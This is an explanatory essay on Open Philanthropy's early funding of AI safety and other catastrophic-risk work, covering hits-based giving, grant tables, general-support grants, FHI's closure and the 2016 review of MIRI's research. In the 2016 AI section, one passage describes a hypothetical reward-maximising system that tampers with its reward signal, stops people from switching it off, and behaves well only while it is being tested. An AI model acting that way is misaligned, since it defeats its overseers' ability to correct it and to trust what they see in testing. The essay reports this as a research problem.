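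Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect that the best grants would often be risky. Foundations have more freedom than companies and governments to support unpopular or slow work. Some donors had also achieved huge successes with such work. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to much larger harvests in poor countries, and Katharine McCormick funded the early development of the contraceptive pill.

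Karnofsky acknowledged that a list of famous successes leaves out the failures. He argued that even before they made the gifts, these donors would probably have been on any short list of the prominent philanthropists in their fields. A list written at the time would be stronger evidence than this judgment made in hindsight.

The approach required Open Philanthropy to give up some ordinary safeguards. It would not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, or try very hard to avoid conflicts of interest. Karnofsky lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, and he thought he would miss some of the best ideas if he barred friends from advising him or applying for money. Staff had to disclose such connections to the decision-makers. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing information about personal relationships with the organisations it funded.

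### Can it justify any bet?

One objection is that expected value can justify almost any grant if the possible benefit is large enough. Even if the risky grant had only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, it would be as good as the safe one if success would prevent 500,000 deaths. Preventing human extinction would have a far larger benefit, so even a tiny chance of success would be enough to justify a grant, and nobody can measure a tiny probability reliably. Failed grants are not evidence against the approach either, because funders who use it expect most grants to fail.

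Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, proposed a study of how often hits-based grants succeed and offered $1,500 to have it done.

Karnofsky asked in his post whether any principled way remained to tell good giving from bad, and answered with a set of working rules. Staff should still judge importance, neglectedness and tractability, and consider both the best and worst plausible results. They should understand a field deeply or rely on someone who does, and find out why other funders have stayed away. Open Philanthropy should also admit its doubts and keep to ordinary standards of honesty, however important a project seems.

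These rules exclude some bets, such as a grant in a crowded field or one that could do serious damage if it went wrong. They do not solve the problem of tiny probabilities, because a careful person who follows them can still be wrong about a 1 per cent chance.

Karnofsky compared the approach with venture capital, and in a 2017 talk for Open Philanthropy he described ten big bets of which nine fail and one does extremely well. But investors eventually learn which companies succeeded and can change how they choose. Funders can learn much less from grants to prevent a catastrophe, because the catastrophe may not happen whether or not the grant helped. The objection is therefore more serious for existential risk than for crop research or the pill, where people could see the results.

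### The 2016 case for AI

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. He was mainly concerned with "transformative AI", which he defined roughly as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky, 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). He put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. He was only moderately confident in this figure, but much more confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent.

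Karnofsky expected AI to be good for the world overall, but he saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. Governments or terrorists might misuse it, or a very capable system might pursue a badly specified goal. He did not think such an accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He argued that the risk was still important because the possible harm more than made up for both the low probability of an accident and the 90 per cent chance that transformative AI would not arrive in time to matter.

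He considered the work highly neglected. A few small organisations were studying the risks, but their staff had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Musk was by then focusing on OpenAI, a new non-profit AI company, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of similar size.

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest doubt. He had thought that future AI might use such different methods that early safety research would be useless. He now gave this concern less weight, partly because current methods were more likely to remain relevant if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Researchers had also described specific problems that people could already work on. One concerned systems that learn by trying to maximise a reward signal, such as the score in a video game. A capable enough system might find that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the signal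 and preventing anyone from switching the system off. It might behave well in testing and do this only later, when it had more options.

Karnofsky added that the money would be useful even if the research failed, because more people would learn about the problem. This argument is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any neglected field, including nanotechnology, which received no funding. He favoured AI because he thought it was much more important. Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, gives more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability than it did in its early years.

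Before the announcement, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations, made a particular effort to find critics, and spoke to 25 people. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most people with a view seemed to support its goals. This is weak evidence, because most of the researchers had not spent much time on the subject and a few prominent people whom the staff thought might be very sceptical declined to talk.

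Karnofsky listed other reasons for doubt. His closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views, AI companies might do all the useful work themselves, and publicity about the risks might lead to hasty regulation, which he thought would probably do more harm than good at the time. There were also few grants ready to make, so the main commitment in 2016 was senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. The staff working on AI included Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI.

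### How the first money was divided

Good Ventures made its first grants for risks other than AI in 2015. The details for September 2016 come from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | Biosecurity | $300,000 |
| July 2015 | Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative | Geoengineering, general support | $500,000 |
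| March 2016 | Future of Life Institute | General support | $100,000 |
| September 2016 | Future of Humanity Institute | Biosecurity | $115,652 |
| September 2016 | University of Cape Town | Research on geomagnetic storms | $493,425 |

The five grants total about $1.5 million. Three early AI grants come to $7.2 million: the contribution to FLI's research competition, $500,000 for MIRI and $5,555,550 for a new centre at Berkeley.

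The split below counts each of these eight grants once, at its full value and under the funder's cause label. The general support grant to FLI therefore counts as "other", although FLI worked largely on AI. The count is incomplete for the middle of 2016, so the shares are approximate.

| | To March 2016 | To September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $1.19 million (57%) | $7.24 million (83%) |
| Biosecurity | $0.30 million (14%) | $0.42 million (5%) |
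| Other catastrophic risks | $0.60 million (29%) | $1.09 million (12%) |

The Berkeley grant accounts for most of the change. Without it, AI would have made up 53 per cent of the total in September 2016. These early shares are a poor guide to the years up to 2019 because a few later grants were much larger. The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was more than three times as large as all eight grants combined.

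Biosecurity had been the top priority in March 2015 but got only a twentieth of the money from these eight grants. The priority was to hire a specialist, and GiveWell wanted that person to find most of the grants. The amounts were also well below the original plan of at least $5 million a year for each chosen cause. The eight grants totalled less than $9 million, while Good Ventures gave $22.8 million to the Against Malaria Foundation in January 2016 alone.

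## General-support grants to new organisations

After Open Philanthropy chose its causes, it had to decide how much control to keep over the money it gave. Levine (2019), in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, describes many of Open Philanthropy's favourite grants as bets on a person who is excellent at work the field needs, with "no-strings-attached support" to do more of it. General support suits this kind of bet, but it is harder to justify for a new organisation because nobody has yet seen how its leaders spend unrestricted money.

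### From the first call to an exit grant

Open Philanthropy has no standard application process. An investigation usually starts with a one-hour call, takes one to three months and needs two to ten hours of the applicant's time. A small grant to a familiar organisation may take a week or less, while a large or complicated one can take nine months or more.

These timings come from the 2020s, but the early procedure was similar. Toner explains in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that the investigator began with basic questions: what the money would mostly pay for, what the organisation could do with more or less of it, who else might fund it and what could go wrong. Senior staff had to express "strong interest" before the investigator took up much more of the applicant's time, and they had to approve the final grant. The investigator, not the applicant, wrote up the case. Some teams later began to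 pay applicants when a long investigation ended without a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* sets the payment at up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 for each further hour.

An investigator assessing a project grant mainly needs to know what the project costs, but one assessing general support needs to consider the whole budget, including reserves, other income and planned hires. Levine found that applicants often asked for too little because they were guessing what a funder would accept. When staff asked what they would do with twice as much, the applicants had usually never considered it.

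The size and length of a grant depend on the organisation's record. In *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, Karnofsky (2015) suggested $100,000 to $250,000 for a team with almost no record. That would pay a small team for a year or two, after which it could use its results to raise more. He worried that a larger first grant would encourage the team to grow too early. Levine recommended two- or three-year grants for small organisations, because they change quickly, and longer commitments for those that need time to recruit senior people.

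Good Ventures or another partner usually carries out the legal checks and pays the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. In 2023 the median time from the start of this stage to payment was 25 days for American non-profits and 52 days for universities. A funder can pay a multi-year grant in instalments and hold some back until the recipient meets a condition. Open Philanthropy did this with FHI in 2018, when part of a large award depended on successful hiring. Such conditions protect the funder, but the recipient can't safely plan on receiving the full amount.

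After payment, the investigator usually checks in about every six months, by phone or with a short form. For most grants, these check-ins replace formal reports. When the grant ends, staff investigate again, reviewing what the organisation has done and considering whether to fund it further. Levine says staff also make predictions before a grant and use them in renewal decisions.

If the funder decides to stop, it may make an exit grant, a last payment that gives the organisation time to find other donors or wind down. In October 2016 Good Ventures gave a $50,000 exit grant to Protect the People, which worked on seasonal migration from Haiti. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, received an exit grant of $1,866,559 in 2023, enough for about a year of operations (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*).

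### An invented example

Suppose a new research group has four people, and each costs $75,000 a year including rent, equipment and taxes. The group spends $300,000 a year, so $600,000 of general support would last two years.

Now suppose the organisation gets the same $600,000 as three project grants. The first is $300,000 for two people to do theoretical research for two years. The second is $150,000 for the other two to work on forecasting in the first year, and the third is $150,000 for the same two to run a training course in the second year.

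With general support, the director can offer everyone a two-year contract. She can also hire a fifth person immediately, though this would raise costs to $375,000 a year and shorten the runway to about 19 months. With the project grants, she can safely offer the forecasters only one year unless they can also teach the course, and she would need a fourth grant to hire a fifth person.

After eight months, the group has spent $200,000 in either case and decides that the forecasting is a dead end. With general support, the two forecasters can start something else the next day, and the group can use all of the remaining $400,000 as it likes. With the project grants, $50,000 of that money is reserved for forecasting, so the group must either finish work it no longer believes in or ask the funder to change the terms.

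If one of the forecasters then resigns and the director doesn't replace her, the general-support funding lasts about 21 months instead of 16. Under the project grants, the director can spend the savings only on forecasting and the course, so the two theoretical researchers gain no extra time.

The project grants do let funders check at the end of the first year whether the forecasting was any good, and refuse to pay for more if it wasn't. A funder that gave general support might learn of the failure only if the director mentioned it in a phone call.

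### Arguments for and against unrestricted money

The main argument for general support is that the people doing the work usually know more about it than the funder does. This matters more when a field has no settled methods. A funder of crop research can specify which trials it wants, but in 2016 nobody could be confident which AI safety research would still be useful for later systems. A detailed project plan would have committed researchers to the funder's guess or to their own first guess. FHI's early European and corporate projects had already shown the drawbacks of restricted funding.

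Restrictions on a grant may also have less effect than they appear to. Suppose an organisation already plans to spend $100,000 of its own money on a survey. If a funder gives it $100,000 for that survey, the organisation still does the survey and has $100,000 free for something else. Levine calls this fungibility and advises staff to ask why the applicant can't do the project with the money it already has. If the applicant has very little money, unrestricted support may be better. If it has enough but prefers to spend it on other things, it may not do the project well.

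This second argument is weaker for new organisations. They have little other money to move around, so a restriction on most of their income controls what they do.

The first argument also assumes that a funder can judge people. Karnofsky thought this was often very difficult, especially with people who had no significant record. He saw two other reasons for philanthropists to pay more attention to plans than investors do. Investors agree that the goal is profit, but an excellent non-profit leader can succeed on their own terms and achieve little that the funder values. A badly run non-profit may also improve, because people who like its goal tend to join it, while in business they would be more likely to start a competitor. He was willing to make a small first grant if he liked either the people or the idea, but he wanted to assess both for the biggest grants.

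A common objection to general support is that it weakens accountability, because the recipient hasn't promised any particular result. As an internal check, Open Philanthropy required investigators to write down the best argument that a grant would achieve nothing and explain why they rejected it. It also encouraged them to make predictions that someone could later mark right or wrong. But by 2019 it had stopped publishing these predictions, so outsiders could no longer use them to judge its record.

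General support can also look like an endorsement of everything an organisation does. A funder can reduce this problem by publishing its doubts, as Open Philanthropy did in some detail in its early years. Toner reports that from around March 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing at length about every grant and concentrated on the larger, more controversial or more interesting ones. For many small grants, it therefore published only the amount and a sentence or two about the purpose.

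A third worry is that an organisation will gradually drift away from the work the donor wanted to support. Drift can be hard to tell from a sensible change of plan. A donor who cared about safety would have welcomed the Singularity Institute's change of mission, but one who wanted a friendly AI soon might have felt misled.

A project grant is often the better choice when a funder wants to support one small part of a large organisation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, for early work on AI policy questions by Peter Eckersley. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) cites his background as a reason for the grant. EFF could have spent an unrestricted grant on privacy lawsuits instead.

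Karnofsky describes several writers on philanthropy who disagree about how closely funders should manage grants. *Money Well Spent*, co-written by Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, recommends setting clear goals, milestones and signs of success from the start. William Schambra, a critic of this approach, puts more trust in local knowledge and common sense. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, an essay about political work, recommends judging an organisation by its ability to adapt and its reputation among people in its field. That advice suits general support well because it focuses on the organisation rather than a list of outputs.

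These arguments about good practice don't establish whether similar organisations achieve more with general support or with project grants. Simply comparing results would be misleading, because funders are more likely to give general support to organisations they already trust, and those organisations would probably do better with project grants too. A fairer test would assign the type of grant at random among applicants of similar quality, but the early AI safety field had too few organisations for this to reveal much. The case for general support in that field rests mainly on these arguments and on what happened to individual grants.

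### How common general support was

Between July 2012 and March 2016, Open Philanthropy and its predecessor recorded 92 grants worth $129.2 million. General-support grants in the table are those with "general support" in their titles.

| Cause | Grants | General support | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | 35 | 28 | 80% | 98% |
| All other causes | 57 | 10 | 18% | 13% |
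| Total | 92 | 38 | 41% | 80% |

Nearly all of the 80 per cent of money given as general support went to health and poverty charities such as GiveDirectly and the Against Malaria Foundation, so the overall figure is misleading for this subject. These charities do well-defined work that can absorb large sums, so unrestricted grants to them carried little risk. In other causes, Open Philanthropy labelled fewer than one grant in five as general support.

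Only four of the grants to "other causes" were for catastrophic risks, including AI. Two of these, to the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative and FLI, were general support and made up 29 per cent of the money for those risks, but four grants are too few to show a policy.

A grant's title also doesn't reliably show how the money was meant to be used. In April 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the Global Animal Partnership $500,000 under the title "General Support", but the grant was for improving and expanding one animal welfare rating programme. Conversely, the founding grants for the centres at Berkeley and Georgetown don't have "general support" in their titles, although each paid to launch a whole organisation.

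The label has not become standard for AI grants since then. Of 25 AI grants Open Philanthropy listed in 2025, only three had it, though those three made up about 31 per cent of the money.

The five organisations in the next table show how much the size and length of these grants varied.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | March 2016 | $100,000 | About one year |
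| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years |
| Future of Humanity Institute | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | No fixed term published |
| AI Impacts | 2018 | $100,000 | Two years |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years |

### The Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts

FLI had impressed Open Philanthropy with its 2015 conference, but its plans for 2016 went well beyond AI. It wanted about $150,000 for a two-person news operation, $100,000 for a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, at least $150,000 for another AI safety conference, and $20,000 for travel to AI conferences. The $100,000 grant would have covered a little under a quarter of these costs.

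Open Philanthropy liked the plans for AI conferences but had doubts about the rest. It didn't think FLI's existing articles were very likely to improve press coverage. It also expected the nuclear campaign to do little to change government policy, even if universities sold their shares in weapons companies. It still saw some value in finding out whether FLI could do good work outside AI.

Open Philanthropy could have restricted the grant to AI conferences and left other donors to pay for the campaign, but this might have made little practical difference because FLI expected to raise the conference money elsewhere anyway. Open Philanthropy also thought FLI would probably raise most or all of what it needed without this grant, but it wasn't very worried about this because it expected the other donors to have similar values. The grant's main effect may still have been to save those donors $100,000.

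Open Philanthropy planned to speak to FLI every three to six months and consider renewal after a year. It intended to ask whether the news articles were good, whether the nuclear campaign had attracted press coverage and whether any university was considering selling its shares. Good Ventures later gave FLI general support of $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020, bringing the total, including the first grant, to $726,000 over five years. The renewals suggest that the funder was reasonably satisfied, but they don't show how well the news site or the campaign did on the points it had planned to ask about.

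AI Impacts started with even less. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) records a first grant of $32,000 for work on strategic questions about AI risk. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2018 with $100,000 over two years, paid through MIRI. That came to $50,000 a year, less than the cost of one person in the invented group above.

The public description of the 2018 grant is very short and lists no reservations, probably because it was a "discretionary" grant. Under a rule Toner describes, senior staff had to agree with at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40 per cent, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10 per cent needed neither and went through a much shorter approval process. The rule let specialists back projects their managers didn't understand, but it also meant less scrutiny and less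 public explanation.

Open Philanthropy's later support for AI Impacts was much larger. It gave another $50,000 in 2020, then $364,893 in general support and $345,000 for a survey of AI experts, and $620,000 in general support in 2023. This is close to what Karnofsky had hoped for in 2015, that a small grant would let a team build a record and then raise more.

### The centres at Berkeley and Georgetown

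The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was a much safer bet because of its leader, Stuart Russell, a senior Berkeley professor and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about. It also expected a centre at a major university to make AI safety a more accepted part of computer science and help researchers move into the subject. Its study of how philanthropists had built other fields suggested that successful efforts often included new academic centres.

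Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, 56 to 74 per cent of his first-year estimate. Russell already had about $2.1 million from FLI, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it was committed or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because such grants were very competitive and secure funding would help Russell recruit.

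Open Philanthropy gave a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. This was a modest forecast for a centre with an eminent leader and five years of funding. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant for another five years and lists the renewal at $11,955,246, more than twice the original amount.

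Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity separate from the university, $705,000 over two years for its work with Russell's centre, CHAI. Part of the grant paid for machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired directly, so they did not need university posts.

The grant for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown was ten times as large as CHAI's. CSET is a think tank that advises the US government on technology and national security, and its first focus was AI. Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more decisions about AI and worried that security officials were too concerned with staying ahead of other countries, which could make accidents and arms races more likely.

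Open Philanthropy based much of its case for funding CSET on the centre's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. It spoke to several leaders in defence, intelligence and policy, and concluded that they respected him. It also thought he was unusually attentive to technological risks and shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. The grant averaged $11 million a year, and Levine explains that CSET needed a five-year commitment to recruit the right people.

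Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists several reservations. Useful advice might be impossible while so little was known about advanced AI. CSET's work might draw attention to AI too early and encourage harmful regulation. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would need to reconsider its support. The same page discloses that Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had previously worked for Open Philanthropy. This probably made it easier for the two organisations to trust each other, but it also made judging the centre impartially harder for the funder.

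In 2021 the support became explicitly unrestricted. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $8 million of general support in January, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38,920,000 over three years. With the founding grant, this comes to $101.9 million. CSET said it had by then grown to more than 50 full-time staff and published more than 120 reports. These figures show that it could recruit and produce work on a large scale, which a new organisation might have failed to do, but they don't measure whether its advice improved any decision about AI.

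Matheny eventually left and became president of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million for him to spend at his discretion.

### The Future of Humanity Institute, 2017 to 2024

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) in general support, its first large grant to the institute. FHI was more than ten years old by then, but most of its income still came from academic grants that arrived irregularly.

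FHI planned to put £1 million of this into reserves and use most of the rest to hire junior staff. Its unrestricted reserves would grow from £327,000 to £1.327 million, which at its spending rate of about £1 million a year would last about 16 months instead of four. The institute could then make firm job offers before it knew the results of grant applications, and keep paying researchers between grants.

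The investigator, Nick Beckstead, considered Bostrom an unusually original thinker and his book *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. He also valued FHI's collaboration with DeepMind. Beckstead knew FHI well, and Sandberg lists him as a co-author, with Bostrom and others, of a 2014 FHI report. This experience was useful for assessing the researchers but made him less independent of them.

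Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists several reservations. FHI's junior researchers worked without much guidance, and the institute had little experience of policy work and limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology. Much of its best work came from Bostrom, who already had funding, so extra money might achieve less than earlier funding if it mainly paid for other people and he didn't supervise them closely. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whom FHI had hired, what they had produced and whether the larger reserves had been useful.

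In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended its next award, of up to £13,428,434 over three years, about eight times as large in pounds as the previous one. It was for work on AI, biosecurity and large strategic questions about humanity's future. The largest parts were for a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. These closely match the weaknesses Open Philanthropy had listed the year before.

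Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists $12,250,810 as committed after several updates up to January 2021. The rest of the award depended on successful hiring. At roughly $1.30 to the pound, the full award would have been about $17.5 million, so Open Philanthropy had committed around 70 per cent of it.

Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted, which is accurate for the 2017 grant, but the 2018 award was for named areas of work and had a hiring condition. It was still much more flexible than the funding for FHI's earlier corporate and European projects, and the institute expanded quickly. Researchers could create their own groups with a lot of independence. The training programme gave young researchers two years to explore the institute's subjects, and FHI also began to fund doctoral students. Just before the pandemic,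 FHI had about 40 staff, and its building was so full that people had to stand in research meetings.

FHI could hire only through Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The 2018 award was the largest donation in the Faculty's history, and its small administration had trouble processing so many appointments. In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. According to Sandberg, much of the award remained unspent as a result. The reserves Open Philanthropy funded in 2017, which were meant to make job offers easier, could not help during the freeze.

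Open Philanthropy continued to support FHI after the freeze began. In 2021 it recommended $3,121,861 over two years, through the university, for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers. It also gave $400,000 for administration and operations through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a separate charity that could pay for some services but couldn't give FHI's researchers new Oxford contracts.

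FHI gradually lost its lead researchers and many of its junior ones. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg tells this story from FHI's side. He blames rigid rules and slow decisions, but the Faculty may have had reasons he leaves out. He accepts some responsibility on FHI's behalf, and The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports his view that the institute might have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the Faculty. More money from Open Philanthropy would not have solved this problem, and the rapid growth its grants paid for may have made the relationship harder.

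Of the organisations in the table, FHI had the most difficulty with its host university. Georgetown let CSET grow to more than 50 people within a few years, so a university host doesn't always stop a grant from being useful. An ordinary grant investigation covers the recipient's leaders, plans and budget, so a funder can easily miss this difference between hosts. For a university institute, the funder also needs to know who can approve a contract, how long it takes to appoint staff and whether the institute could leave with its staff and money.

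FHI's AI governance programme, which had become the institute's largest team, separated from Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Open Philanthropy gave it $2,995,207 in general support in February 2025.

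## The grants to MIRI and the problem of judging its research

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI almost $15 million between 2016 and 2020 while remaining sceptical of MIRI's research. The doubts began in June 2010, when Karnofsky told GiveWell readers that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute did not look like a strong choice for donors.

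### The 2012 critique and the reply

In May 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained at length why GiveWell still had no plan to recommend the institute.

The institute argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way, would pursue its goal so effectively that nobody could stop it. Its designers would therefore need a theory of how to give it a "Friendly" goal. Karnofsky expected any such theory to contain a mistake. Even if the institute built an AGI and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the theory before switching the machine on, he put the chance of disaster at more than 90 per cent, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

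Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. He called software that only presents its conclusions a "tool", and software that acts on them an "agent". Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route but doesn't drive the car. He saw no reason why an AGI couldn't be a tool, and he worried that the institute was encouraging people to build agents. Finally, he doubted that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. If specialised programs improved gradually, they might change the world so much that a theory from 2012 would be useless.

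He also had a low opinion of the organisation. Few impressive outsiders had endorsed its arguments, and he could find no public statement in which Thiel agreed with its specific views. The staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and they avoided tests that might show whether they were as capable as they believed. The 2009 theft had cost the institute more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget.

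Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe would justify a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, which holds money for later gifts to charity. He thought this would do more for the institute's mission than donating to the institute directly, partly because it would give the institute a reason to improve.

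Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and largely accepted it. He thought some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and that the institute had never clearly explained why the others were wrong. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), the institute said it was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its books. MIRI has published an independent accountant's review for each year from 2012 and a full audit for each year from 2016.

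The institute conceded much less on the technical argument. Yudkowsky replied that the designers of a tool would face many of the same problems as the designers of an agent, such as getting the system to model the world and its user correctly, and would need the same experts. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard to build, but thought people who didn't try to build it would almost certainly get an unfriendly AI. Karnofsky answered that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team needed to be.

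### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that a subject this important must have experts somewhere, and that they were ignoring MIRI because they had good counterarguments. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he describes how he gave up this assumption. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Few of their colleagues had a concrete reason to dismiss the risks. Most seemed uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

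The response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky more. He thought the book's message was close to MIRI's and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools and agents. He also came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools, because researchers were making rapid progress with systems that learn by pursuing a reward.

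By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He published a summary, *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, on 6 September 2016, the day MIRI announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy. His conclusion made MIRI harder to dismiss, but it also left Open Philanthropy with no obvious group of experts to judge MIRI's papers.

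### How the 2016 review worked

Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey did much of the work of evaluating MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, which might show what an additional researcher would contribute. This also avoided older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

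All five belonged to "Agent Foundations", MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal system should reason and make decisions. Most dealt with logical uncertainty. For example, a person may not know whether a distant digit of π is 5, although the answer follows from the definition of π. Under the usual rules of probability, a perfectly consistent reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it must give every such statement a probability of 0 or 1. MIRI wanted rules for a reasoner with limited time, which might give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance until it had calculated the digit.

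| Work | Subject | Inside reviewers | Outside reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Programs that reason about similar programs | 2 | 1 | Technically impressive, according to the outside reviewer |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 | Competent but unimpressive |
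| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 | Competent but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (unpublished result) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 0 | No separate verdict published |

The inside reviewers of the four papers came from a group of four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Dewey and Christiano assessed the unpublished result, which MIRI had asked them to keep confidential. For the outside reviews, Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student. (The write-up accounts for only seven outside reviews and doesn't explain the difference.)

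Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to AI safety, and spoke with MIRI's staff many times. Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a whole day to compare their impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. The advisers' discussion suggested that the reviewed work as a whole was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A supervised student would have been much faster. This comparison covers only five pieces of work, chosen to favour newer staff, so it doesn't measure MIRI's whole output.

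Open Philanthropy judged the relevance of MIRI's research less favourably, though more tentatively. The advisers generally didn't think solving the Agent Foundations problems was crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also announced a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning, but had done too little work on it to review.

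### MIRI's prediction

Before the reviews, MIRI predicted that even if it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its staff. If MIRI was right, the negative reviews were weak evidence that the research was poor.

Suppose a donor thinks the research has a 50 per cent chance of being good. If reviewers would give poor reviews to 80 per cent of good research of this kind and 95 per cent of bad research, poor reviews should lower the donor's estimate only to about 46 per cent. If they would give poor reviews to only 20 per cent of the good research and still 95 per cent of the bad, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. Open Philanthropy had no independent way to find out which assumption was closer to the truth.

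The prediction was not evidence in MIRI's favour either, because an organisation with weak research would also have good reason to make it. It also resembled behaviour Karnofsky had criticised in 2012, when he thought the institute too readily explained away other people's lack of interest. MIRI (2016) conceded that the reviews were "generally negative" and that most of the criticisms were reasonable, and described its own predictions as low-confidence.

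Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, replied to individual reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He agreed that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" were not very compelling on their own. "Inductive Coherence" described a way to respect logical relations between statements, so that two claims that can't both be true never have probabilities adding up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" described a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The simplest versions of the two methods didn't work together, but MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction, a more general method that the outside reviewers never saw and that Soares considered much more interesting.

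Some of the disagreement was about what would count as progress. One reviewer objected that an algorithm that searches all possible proofs would be far too slow to be practical. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing theories of ideal reasoning could not run on any computer, even in principle, so he regarded a very slow method as an advance. Another reviewer liked the general subject but thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares said MIRI chose questions that didn't suit the field's usual methods because other researchers were likely to neglect them.

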